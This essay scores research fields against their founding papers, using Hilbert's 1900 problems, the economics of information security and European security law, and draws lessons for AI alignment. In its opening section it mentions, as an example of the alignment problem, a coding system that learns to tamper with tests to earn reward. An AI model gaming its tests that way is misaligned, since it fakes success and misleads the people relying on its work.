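# What became of research fields announced by founding papers, and what their record suggests for AI alignment

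## What a founding paper promises and how to check it

Some research fields begin with a text in which researchers, or their funders, name a set of problems and ask several disciplines to work on them together. Such a text is a founding paper, whether it is an article, a workshop call or a funder's call for proposals, and the problems it sets are its predicted problems. The practice is old. David Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900) traces the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics, to a public challenge in which John Bernoulli asked his contemporaries to find the curve of quickest descent.

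Four more recent fields have founding papers old enough to check. The economics of information security began in 2001, when the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives, as well as bad engineering, make systems insecure. Research on fairness in machine learning formed around a 2014 workshop call that consisted largely of questions about discrimination by automated systems. Explainable AI formed around a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which stated the goals of the research. AI and law goes back to a speculative 1970 article in which Bruce Buchanan and Thomas Headrick considered whether computers could model lawyers' reasoning.

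A founding paper's form affects what anyone can check later. An argument contains claims that data can support or refute. Questions in a workshop call can go unanswered without anyone noticing. A funder's goals are easier to score because they usually come with a budget and an end date. A speculative article may offer little to check beyond the claim that something is worth trying.

Alignment is a younger field with its own founding papers. The term refers both to the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend and to research on that problem. Engineers have to train a system on some measure of success, but it is hard to capture everything people want in one measure. For example, a coding system rewarded when tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's aim as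 aligning systems with intended rather than specified rewards. The field's best-known lists of problems date from 2014 and later, so even the oldest is only about twelve years old. Older fields have had more time to work on their lists, and their record is some evidence of how such lists tend to fare.

### Three questions and five verdicts

People who ask whether a field "worked" often treat three questions as one: whether the field survived, whether anyone solved its predicted problems, and whether anything changed outside research.

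Survival is the easiest to establish, since conferences and journals leave public records. The fairness workshop grew into an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. But survival is weak evidence of success. Hilbert thought that a branch of science stays alive as long as it has plenty of problems, and on that view a field may persist because nobody has solved what it set out to solve. Artificial intelligence has also outlived its original plan. Andrus and colleagues recount that computer scientists, logicians and psychologists met at Dartmouth and MIT to plan how to reach human-like capabilities. Their plan relied on symbolic reasoning. Later researchers abandoned it for other approaches, including learning methods inspired by the brain, and the field has grown larger than ever through those approaches.

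The third question is about uptake, the use of a field's results in law, products or professional practice. Uptake does not depend on whether the field has solved its problems. A legislature can write a term into a statute before researchers agree on its meaning, and a theorem can solve a problem completely without being used outside mathematics.

Only the second question calls for a verdict on each predicted problem, and five verdicts cover the possible outcomes.

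| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Solved as posed | Researchers did what the founding paper asked for, in its own terms |
| Solved in a narrower form | Researchers solved a restricted version and left the rest |
| Shown impossible as posed | A proof rules out any solution that meets the original demands |
| Overtaken by another method | People reached the purpose by a different route, and the original problem lost most of its point |
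| Open | None of these has happened |

Grammar parsing is a clear example of a problem that another method made mostly unnecessary to solve. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how language programs before 2018 passed text through a chain of modules, which split it into sentences, reduced words to their base forms, tagged the parts of speech and parsed the grammar. Engineers wrote many of these modules by hand or trained them one by one. Then single neural networks that learned the whole task from nearly raw text began to do better. Most applications stopped needing a grammar parser, although nobody had built a perfect one or shown that it was impossible.

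The verdict that a problem was solved in a "narrower form" needs the most careful checking. Leech and colleagues reviewed the ten "hard problems" of AI2050, a $125 million philanthropic programme, which include alignment. They asked whether problems of this kind are "wicked", meaning that they have no solution at all, and concluded that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions". This is sensible research advice, and Hilbert similarly held that mathematicians often fail at a problem because they have not yet solved the simpler ones beneath it. But it is too generous as a rule for scoring, because almost any large problem has some sharpened version that somebody has solved. A verdict of "narrower form" is therefore of little use to a reader unless it comes with a statement of what the narrowing left out.

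### Hilbert's list as a worked example

Hilbert's own problems are a good test of the method. He presented ten of them at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900 and published the full list of 23 soon afterwards. He was addressing an existing discipline rather than founding one, but his list is easier to check than most founding papers because much of it is exact and mathematicians have had 126 years to work on it.

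Max Dehn solved the third problem almost at once, in 1900. In the plane, one can prove that two triangles with equal bases and heights have equal areas by cutting one into pieces and rearranging them into the other. Euclid's proof of the corresponding theorem about pyramids relied instead on ever finer approximations. Hilbert suspected that cutting and rearranging could never replace that argument, and he asked for a rigorous proof that it could not. Dehn found a quantity, which depends on the lengths of a solid's edges and the angles between the faces that meet there, that stays the same however one cuts up and reassembles the solid. Two solids with equal volumes can differ in this quantity, and then neither can be cut up and rearranged into the other. The verdict is "solved as posed" because Hilbert had asked for a proof of impossibility.

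The tenth problem had the opposite fate. Hilbert asked for a process, which we would now call an algorithm, that would determine in a finite number of operations whether any given Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) has a whole-number solution. According to the survey *Martin Davis* (2025), no rigorous general notion of an algorithm existed in 1900, so nobody could have stated precisely what it would mean for no such process to exist.

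Logicians supplied the notion in the 1930s, and the proof that followed runs in three steps.

1. A set of numbers is *listable* if a program can print its members one after another. It is *Diophantine* if some equation with a parameter *a* has a solution exactly when *a* belongs to the set. The perfect squares are Diophantine, for example, because *a* − *x*² = 0 has a whole-number solution exactly when *a* is a square. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all possible values in turn. The logician Martin Davis conjectured the converse, that every listable set is Diophantine.
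2. Alan Turing's work implies that for some listable sets no program can decide, for every number, whether it belongs to the set. If such a set is also Diophantine, then Hilbert's process would decide membership after all, by testing the equation for each *a*. The process therefore cannot exist if Davis's conjecture is true.
3. What remained was to prove the conjecture. By 1960, according to *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026), Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had a negative answer for equations with unknowns in the exponents, and they had reduced the original case to finding a single Diophantine function of a suitable kind. Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970.

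Hilbert would have had some reason to accept this as a settlement. In the preamble to the list he counted impossibility proofs as solutions, "although in another sense than that originally intended", and gave perpetual motion as an example from outside mathematics. After attempts to build such a machine failed, physicists asked what must hold in nature if it is impossible, and this led them to the conservation of energy. But Hilbert had asked for a process, and none exists. The label "shown impossible as posed" records that the request failed and that the answer is final, while "open" or "solved" would each obscure one of these facts.

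Hilbert's twenty-third problem can't be clearly scored as solved or open. Hilbert wanted the "further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", and he said that this was a general problem, unlike the definite ones before it. In a centenary review, *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, Grattan-Guinness (2000) asked why Hilbert did not urge the same for every branch of mathematics. Mathematicians have since developed the methods a great deal, so a scorer could have marked the problem solved by 1910 or could keep marking it open indefinitely. The honest course is to leave such an item out of the count and report the omission.

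The best-known part of the eighth problem is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. The hypothesis is that all zeros of this function have real part ½, apart from a well-understood set on the negative real line. If so, the primes stay as close to their expected frequency as possible. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found together with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge published 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. On the day of the release Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved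 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, cited Alpöge as saying that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long.

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds: experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis; dozens of people compiled the code without errors; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement; and several separate proof checkers accepted the argument. The first and third grounds concern the wording of the question, not the reasoning, so even for a problem this exact, a good part of the work of certifying a solution was checking that it answered the original question.

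Several of Hilbert's problems contain more than one question, and each question needs its own verdict. The eighth includes the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and the question whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. All three remain open, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone would not solve the whole problem. Grattan-Guinness points out that the fifth contains both a specific question about continuous groups and a broader one. Mathematicians answered the specific question in the 1950s but are still far from a general answer to the broader one.

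A verdict also doesn't measure a problem's worth. Hilbert valued problems for the methods people invent while working on them. His example was Fermat's last theorem, which had led Ernst Kummer to the theory of ideal numbers although nobody had come near a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the proof came first, and the Lean and Mathlib communities are looking forward to the work that will explain its ideas.

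### Traps in scoring

Few founding papers are as exact as Hilbert's eighth problem, and many are as open-ended as his twenty-third. The first AI2050 problem, for example, is to solve the limitations of current AI that are "critical to enabling further breakthrough progress". Any breakthrough would show that researchers had overcome some limitation, and the next would show that others had remained, so no breakthrough could show that the problem was solved. Scorers can partly correct for this by judging a paper against the most checkable sentence in its original text, but they should not substitute a sharper one of their own.

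A reader who knows how things turned out will find foresight in an old text that its first readers could not have found. Early verdicts can also be badly wrong. Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in early AI, once told a speaker that neural networks were "an idea with no future", and Leech and colleagues credit Minsky and Seymour Papert's proofs about the limits of shallow networks with keeping two generations of researchers away from the field. Someone who scored the neural-network programme in 2005 might reasonably have written "overtaken by another method", a verdict that would have looked absurd by 2015. Verdicts should therefore carry the year they were made, especially in AI, where they quickly become outdated. Leech and colleagues warned that many of their own claims about the limits of AI could be invalid within a year or two.

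Credit is harder still to assign, because a change that comes after a founding paper may not have been caused by it. Neural networks owe much of their success to a fall in the cost of the computation they need, by a factor of trillions, and to graphics chips that manufacturers had developed for realistic 3D images. Andrus and colleagues write that interest in fairness research was spurred partly by an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequalities in software for pretrial detention, and by legal arguments that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. If a government later regulates such software, the researchers, the journalists and the lawyers could all claim some credit. To credit the field, one should be able to show how its work contributed, for example through a regulator who cites its papers or a company that adopts its tools.

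Checking only whether a list's problems were solved also misses important work that the list left out. Hilbert set no problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic. Grattan-Guinness thinks this excusable, since none of the three was a normal part of mathematics in 1900. But all three became major subjects and later helped to solve several of the problems Hilbert did set. The tenth, for example, was settled with tools from logic.

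The most serious trap is forgetting the fields that failed. Hilbert's lecture met with "a rather desultory discussion", according to Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for the American Mathematical Society. Two people commented, and one of them, Giuseppe Peano, said that colleagues had essentially solved the second problem already. A Swiss journal gave the lecture five lines in a five-page report. Little in this reception suggested that mathematicians would still be working through the list in 2026, and it is famous now because they took it up. Lists that got the same lukewarm reception and were then forgotten are much harder to find, so a success rate based on famous founding papers will be too high. Security economics, fairness, explainable AI, and AI and law share this bias because they all survived long enough to have a record. Only a comparison with other announced fields,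 including some that shrank or were absorbed into neighbouring fields, can show how large the bias is.

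## Economics of information security: the claims of 2001 and the data since

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had learned from his work on cash-machine fraud that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though they bore more of the liability for card fraud. This puzzled him, and in May 2000 he discussed it with the economist Hal Varian. As Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics*, Varian saw a classic case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The law shielded British banks from the cost of fraud, so they grew careless.

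Varian gave Anderson a copy of *Information Rules*, his book with Carl Shapiro on the economics of networks. Anderson worked its ideas into a textbook he was finishing, then turned the new material into a paper. He presented it in Banff in October 2001 and, to a smaller audience of about 17, at a security conference that December. He and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) at Berkeley in June 2002. Others had already made similar points. A 1991 report by the US National Research Council had a chapter on why the security market had not worked well, and in 2000 the computer scientist Jean Camp proposed tradable "pollution" permits for insecure systems. Anderson thinks the workshop turned such scattered observations into a discipline. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore 2006) surveyed that discipline in *Science*.

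In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson supported his claim about bad incentives with several mechanisms, each an explanation that data can support or undermine. Each also poses a problem, since somebody would have to change the incentives before security improved.

### Liability and externalities

Anderson opened with the example of banks. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and used the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

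Four countries are a small sample, and their banks differ in more than the burden of proof, but later evidence points the same way. *The Sutton effect*, Wendy Grossman's net.wars column on the 2026 workshop, describes a study by Lina Alkarmi, Armin Sarabi and Mingyan Liu of three major data breaches. They estimated what the breaches cost the people whose data leaked, and in two of the three cases the company's settlement with consumers was smaller than the lower bound of their estimate. For the United States as a whole, they put this cost at $7 billion in 2021, or nearly $300 per victim. Companies do bear some of the cost of attacks. Another team at the workshop, using financial statements instead of share prices, found that firms recover less fully than is usually thought. The explanation has held up well, but the problem is still open because firms that lose data do not bear the full cost.

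An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on someone other than the person who makes it. Anderson's example was the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker takes over many computers and uses them to flood a website with traffic. The computers' owners might happily spend $100 to protect their own machines, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to protect Amazon. Varian proposed that the networks where the traffic originates should bear the cost, since they could pressure their users. Anderson compared the situation to an overgrazed village common and concluded that the solution was regulatory rather than technical.

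Varian later showed that the kind of effort matters too. Anderson and Moore explain in *Information Security Economics* that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while finding its flaws depends on all the testers' combined work. Adding programmers therefore makes a system less reliable and adding testers makes it more reliable, so a software company should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers.

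Denial-of-service attacks were still a topic at the 2024 workshop, where Richard Clayton, a former director of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, described attacks that use "reflectors". The attacker sends small requests under the victim's forged address to other people's servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Fixing these servers is tedious, protects only others, and may lose the provider paid traffic. Clayton began posting a weekly list of the largest such attacks on a private channel, where providers could trace them to their source. According to net.wars, the attacks dropped noticeably. Clayton and Ben Collier credit the personal ties and shared values of senior network engineers. This fits poorly with the argument of 2001, since neither a regulator nor a price had changed anyone's incentives. The drop also involved only one type of attack, so the verdict on the wider problem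 is "open".

### Lemons and platform races

Anderson used George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market to explain why security products are bad. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, buyers notice they are getting only lemons, and the price falls to $1,000. If buyers of security software can't judge quality either, vendors have little reason to supply good products.

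Anderson thought that independent evaluation, the obvious remedy, had gone wrong. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for the one who asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the results unsatisfactory in all of them, but this is limited evidence because it is one expert's selection of cases that had already gone wrong. Ben Edelman's study of website seals is better evidence. According to Anderson's *Economics and Security Resource Page*, its main result was that sites with a well-known seal of approval were much more likely to be malicious than sites without one. Crooks have more to gain from a certificate, so lax vetting attracts them.

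A study that Camp presented in 2024 found that people will pay for security if the label is simple. But someone still has to work out what the label should say, and Anderson and Moore point out that the software market can be worse than a lemons market, because often even the vendor does not know how secure the product is. The verdict is "open", though the diagnosis has good support.

Anderson explained the weak security of Windows 95 and 98 by the economics of software platforms. Software markets tend to have one winner, because a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. Speed therefore matters more than quality, and Anderson called it "perfectly rational" for a company to ship on Tuesday and get the product right by version 3. The company must also attract outside developers, and mandatory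 security would make their work harder.

The explanation is plausible, but the facts it was meant to explain do not test it, because Anderson already knew them. Anderson and Moore added a claim that is easier to check, that a vendor that has won the race will add security in a form that locks its customers in. Anderson saw such an attempt in Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to build a security chip into PCs. Microsoft could not make the system work and shipped Windows Vista without it, so the episode is better evidence of the company's motives, as Anderson read them, than of what dominant vendors achieve. Lock-in is easier to observe. Chitra Marti, who studied a decade of electronic medical records, reported in 2024 that hospitals rarely change their software even after a breach, although they do adopt new security measures. A vendor that loses few customers after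 a breach still has reason to put speed first, and this problem too is open.

### The attacker's advantage

Anderson illustrated his last mechanism with a calculation. A large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one, so testers find about one bug per 1,000 hours. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, can test for 10,000,000 hours a year and finds about 10,000. Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed, and the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug after a year is 10,000,000 divided by a billion, or 1%. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take ten times as many hours and overstate Brian's chance.

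Anderson saw three possible ways to overcome the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy can recruit 100 helpers and still have far less to do than Brian. A single fix, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, which he thought unlikely because it would put off developers.

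The calculation assumes that different testers, working independently, find different bugs. At the 2004 workshop Eric Rescorla argued that typical systems contain so many flaws that publishing and patching them does not improve the software enough to make up for easier attacks on unpatched machines. Rahul Telang replied that vendors would not patch at all without publication. Andy Ozment, a student of Anderson's, then tested the calculation's assumption against bug reports. He found that people do tend to rediscover the same vulnerabilities, so Brian's search overlaps with Paddy's more than the model allows. He and Stuart Schechter also examined unchanged code in the core of an open-source operating system in the BSD family, and found that the rate at which people reported new vulnerabilities in that code fell over six years.

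This result contradicts the claim that old code never gets safer, at least for one unusually stable body of code, but commercial products keep acquiring new code with new bugs. As net.wars notes, AI tools that search for vulnerabilities now expose flaws to attackers and also give developers a chance to fix them. Anderson's model does not show which side gains more, since that depends on who searches first and how quickly users install the fixes. The larger problem of defending every point in a system against an attacker who can choose any one of them is still open.

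### How much to spend

Anderson hoped that security could become a matter of "rational risk management". Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out what that would mean for a firm's budget. Let *L* be the loss from a breach and *v* the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more. Let *S*(*z*) be the probability that remains after it spends *z*. The net benefit of spending *z* is then

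(*v* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*,

and the firm should stop when its last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad classes of the function *S*, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) restates the result, the best amount never exceeds *vL*/e, where e is about 2.718. That is roughly 37% of the expected loss *vL*.

The number can be derived from one of these classes, in which each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Then *S*(*z*) = *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well security spending works. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. With *x* = *kvL*, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is ln(*x*)/*x*. This share is zero at *x* = 1, where security works too poorly to be worth buying. It rises to its maximum of 1/e at *x* = e, then falls as security becomes so effective that a small budget is enough.

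If a firm faces a 0.6 probability of a breach that would cost it $1,000,000, its expected loss is $600,000 and the ceiling on its security budget is $600,000/e, or about $221,000. If the best budget for the firm equals that ceiling, spending it reduces the breach probability to about 0.22. This saves about $379,000 in expected losses, or about $159,000 after subtracting the spending. If the spending were twice as effective, the best budget would fall to about $187,000.

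Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every reasonable breach function, and it does not. In a counterexample published at WEIS in 2006, the best budget is half the expected loss, and under looser assumptions it can approach 100%. Suppose the same firm could remove its entire risk by replacing $500,000 of equipment, and the risk fell in proportion to the money spent. Every dollar would save $1.20, so the firm should spend the full $500,000, or 83% of its expected loss. The ceiling holds when each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In this example the share keeps growing, because each dollar removes the same amount from a shrinking remainder.

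The Robert H. Smith School of Business, which employs the model's authors, counts more than 2,100 citations and calls it a widely applied benchmark in *‘Evolving Cyber Fraud Threats’ Highlight Latest Forum on Financial Information Systems* (2026). Citations don't measure how companies set budgets, though, and a firm has to know *v*, *L* and *S* to calculate its best level of spending. Because *L* includes only the firm's own loss, a company could follow the model perfectly and still spend too little from its customers' point of view, which was Anderson's original complaint. The model solves a narrower form of the budgeting problem, which leaves out other people's losses and investments whose benefits come all at once.

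### Counting the cost of cybercrime

In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms company BAE, put the annual cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion. It attributed most of this to espionage and the theft of business secrets, and few experts believed the estimate. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked Anderson, Barton and colleagues for more defensible figures. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, their 2012 study, separated criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. It also sorted crimes by how much the internet had changed them.

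| Type of crime | Typical annual cost per citizen | Indirect and defence costs |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, such as tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the amounts stolen |
| Transitional, such as payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars | Defence costs are similar to losses; indirect costs are several times higher |
| New, such as fake antivirus software | Tens of cents for a common scam | At least ten times what the criminals earn |

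The best-known example is Rustock, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Rustock earned its operators about $3.5 million according to Anderson's history of the field, or $2.7 million according to the 2012 study. Fighting spam cost roughly $1 billion worldwide. If a third of that was due to Rustock, the rest of the world spent between $95 and $125 for every dollar the operators made. The study concluded that governments should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals. The police got £20 million of an extra £650 million that Britain had set aside for cyber-security.

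These figures are rough. For many crimes the team had only British data, which they scaled up using Britain's share of the world economy, about 5%. They estimated companies' general defence costs at $10 billion and warned that only the order of magnitude was probably right. They also refused to print a total, in case people quoted it without the caveats.

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Phones had replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud, but costs per citizen were still of the same order. Surveys of victims had confirmed a guess from 2012 that about half of property crime was online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of payments. New crimes had also grown. Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, cited FBI figures for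 scams in which criminals trick businesses by email into sending them money. Reported losses from these scams rose from $226 million in 2014 to about $1.3 billion in 2018. The advice to arrest more criminals had not been widely followed, and the team wrote in a blog summary, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Light Blue Touchpaper), that most cybercriminals operate with impunity.

Clayton acknowledged that much of the data in this research came from companies under confidentiality agreements, so other researchers could not reproduce the results, and he said that this "does not really look like science". The Cambridge centre, which he directed at the time, was already sharing its datasets with other academics who signed an agreement. More recent estimates use different methods. Rustam Jamilov, Hélène Rey and Ahmed Tahoun measured cyber risk from the language of earnings calls at more than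 14,000 firms. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026), gives a "back-of-the-envelope" global cost of about $1 trillion a year. This figure estimates firms' exposure to risk, so it can't be compared directly with a tally of crimes. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments still lack the measurements they would need to tell which security policies work. Researchers have solved part of the measurement problem. They know the rough size of several kinds of cybercrime, but not the total or how much a given policy reduces it.

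### Insurance as a source of discipline

In the early 2000s many people in the field hoped that insurers would give firms a reason to improve their security, which customers could not do. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, argued that insurers did this by inspecting a firm before covering it and charging less if its security was good. Some application forms had about 250 questions, and insurers followed them with physical and technical inspections. Policies also excluded losses that occurred after a firm had failed to maintain its security. Majuca and colleagues believed that insurers were overcoming the information problems that might otherwise have wrecked the market. They cited an industry estimate that the market could be worth $2.5 billion by 2005.

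In 2002 optimists predicted that insurers would sell billions of dollars of cyber cover a year. At the 2005 workshop Rainer Böhme asked why this had still not happened. The market arrived later. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts total premiums at over $14 billion in its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury. Growth has slowed since the boom, and US premiums fell by 7% in 2024.

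The forecast also said that insurance would discipline firms' security, but there is much less evidence of this than of the market's growth. According to FDD, underwriting has not changed firms' security as much as policymakers expected. Insurers still rely mainly on applicants' own accounts of their security, and they have not used the claims process to check whether policyholders did what they had promised. Security chiefs do report that underwriting gives them leverage with their boards. FDD is lobbying for a government reinsurance scheme, so it has a reason to stress the market's failures, but its central explanation was proposed long before its campaign began.

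That explanation is correlated risk. A fire insurer can cover houses in many towns because they rarely burn on the same night. A computer worm can simultaneously hit every customer who runs the same program, so the insurer must hold enough capital to pay all of them. Böhme and Gaurav Kataria showed early on that for some such risks, this capital costs too much for a market to exist. The problem follows from the network economics in Anderson's paper. If software markets tend towards a few dominant suppliers, an insurer's customers will mostly depend on the same ones, and FDD notes that three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. net.wars cites an estimate that insurance covered only 10% to 20% of this.

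The market forecast came true many years late. The forecast that insurers would enforce better security is still unresolved, though the best evidence so far is against it.

### The field at its twenty-fifth workshop

WEIS returned to Berkeley for its twenty-fifth meeting on 2 and 3 June 2026. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) lists topics including privacy, online crime, insurance, security regulation and geopolitics, so the field has survived and spread well beyond its founding paper. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, gave the keynote, now named after Anderson, on systemic cyber risk, the danger of a catastrophic failure that spreads through the economy. In her abstract in the *Program* (2026), she describes a "disconnect" between the general agreement that this is a very serious problem and what firms and governments do about it.

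Researchers have begun to measure this risk. Eling, Haeusle and colleagues (2026) added a cyber-security factor, based on market prices, to a standard model of how much capital banks would lack in a crisis. At its peak, the extra shortfall was about a quarter of the conventional one. A small group of global banks accounted for most of it, and size and debt were poor predictors of which banks these were. Regulators who look only at conventional stress tests would therefore miss how large the extra shortfall is and, to a large extent, which banks face it.

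*Systemic Cyber Risk*, the paper by Athey, Gandal and Moore behind the keynote, treats the problem as one of incentives that policy could improve, which is Anderson's diagnosis applied to a larger danger. The verdict on it is "open". A seminar abstract for the paper names two sets of remedies. One would provide security as a public good and reduce information asymmetries, the gaps between what sellers and buyers know. The other relies on the insurance industry.

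## Fifteen proposals by security economists, checked against European law

In 2007 ENISA, the European Union's security agency, commissioned a study of why the market was failing to produce secure systems and what Europe could do about it. Anderson, Böhme and colleagues published the study, *Security Economics and The Internal Market*, in March 2008, with fifteen recommendations. While they were writing it, the British government admitted that it had lost the child-benefit records of 25 million people.

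Most of the recommendations name a law to pass or a task for ENISA, which makes them easier to score than the 2001 paper. The table records only uptake, not whether the underlying problem was solved.

| No. | Recommendation | Uptake by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comprehensive breach-notification law | Adopted in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 |
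| 2 | Published statistics on losses from electronic crime | Partly adopted: a 2015 directive makes payment firms report fraud |
| 3 | ENISA figures on the spam and bad traffic that internet providers emit | No matching duty in ENISA's 2019 mandate |
| 4 | Fixed damages against providers that leave infected machines connected | Not adopted |
| 5 | Network-connected equipment that is secure by default | Adopted in the Cyber Resilience Act, but applies only from December 2027 |
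| 6 | Responsible disclosure of flaws, and vendor liability for unpatched software | Partly adopted: disclosure rules are in the Cyber Resilience Act, and liability covers some kinds of harm |
| 7 | Free security patches, separate from new features | Adopted in the Cyber Resilience Act, with exceptions |
| 8 | Common procedures for disputes over electronic payments | Partly adopted: the 2015 directive sets common rules on refunds and proof |
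| 9 | A directive with sanctions against abusive online marketers | Partly adopted: since 2009 businesses harmed by spam can sue, but companies have weaker protection than individuals |
| 10 | ENISA research on consumer law for online commerce | Overtaken: the EU has since rewritten much of that law |
| 11 | ENISA advice to competition authorities on diversity | No matching duty in ENISA's 2019 mandate |
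| 12 | Research on failures of internet exchange points, and pressure for resilience | Adopted: ENISA published a study in 2011, and a 2016 directive brought exchange points under security rules |
| 13 | Pressure on 15 states to ratify the Cybercrime Convention | Outcome nearly achieved: all but Ireland had ratified by 2021 |
| 14 | An EU body for cooperation against cybercrime | Adopted: Europol opened a cybercrime centre in 2013 |
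| 15 | ENISA as champion of security researchers and firms | No matching duty in ENISA's 2019 mandate |

By this count, the actions of legislators or agencies largely match six of the recommendations and partly match four others. The three entries about ENISA's mandate are the least certain, because an agency can do such work informally. They may also change, because the European Commission has proposed replacing that mandate (*Impact Assessment Report*, 2026).

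### Breach notification

In September 2002, California passed the first American breach-notification law, which required organisations to tell people when an unauthorised person had acquired their data. At least 34 other states had followed by the time Anderson, Böhme and colleagues published *Security Economics and European Policy*, a shorter version of their recommendations. They liked these laws because legislators did not have to specify how firms should protect data. They expected that publicity would punish careless firms and that competent ones would no longer lose business to rivals that cut corners.

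The economists also wanted firms to report every breach to a central clearing house, where journalists, investors and researchers could find even the small ones. They wanted letters to victims to give clear advice, because some American companies had hidden such letters among marketing material and many letters had only confused their recipients.

The GDPR covers all sectors, as the economists had asked. An organisation must report a breach of personal data to its national data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. But the authority doesn't have to publish the reports, so Europe has no public clearing house and firms can keep many breaches from the public.

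The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify several digital laws, would move breach notification rules further from the 2008 proposal. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, it would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. LexBlog (2025) also describes a single platform, set up by ENISA, where firms could file reports under several laws at once. This would be closer to the economists' clearing house, but the higher threshold would keep lower-risk breaches out of it.

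The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and no obligation had changed by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

The best-known test of whether such laws work is a 2011 article by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, who studied identity theft reported to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one. This accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

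That is a small effect. According to the article, up to 35% of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, so identity theft overall would have fallen by about 2% at most. An earlier version, presented at WEIS in 2008, found no statistically significant effect.

The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the data come from victims' complaints, and a letter about a breach may prompt someone to check their accounts and complain. A company that must notify its Californian customers may also improve security for everyone else, which would narrow the measured gap between states. But a later study by Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari, using American data from 2005 to 2017, also found that the laws reduced identity theft only slightly. It found too that the wider security community learned more about breaches where state attorneys general published the notices, which supports the part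 of the 2008 proposal that the GDPR left out.

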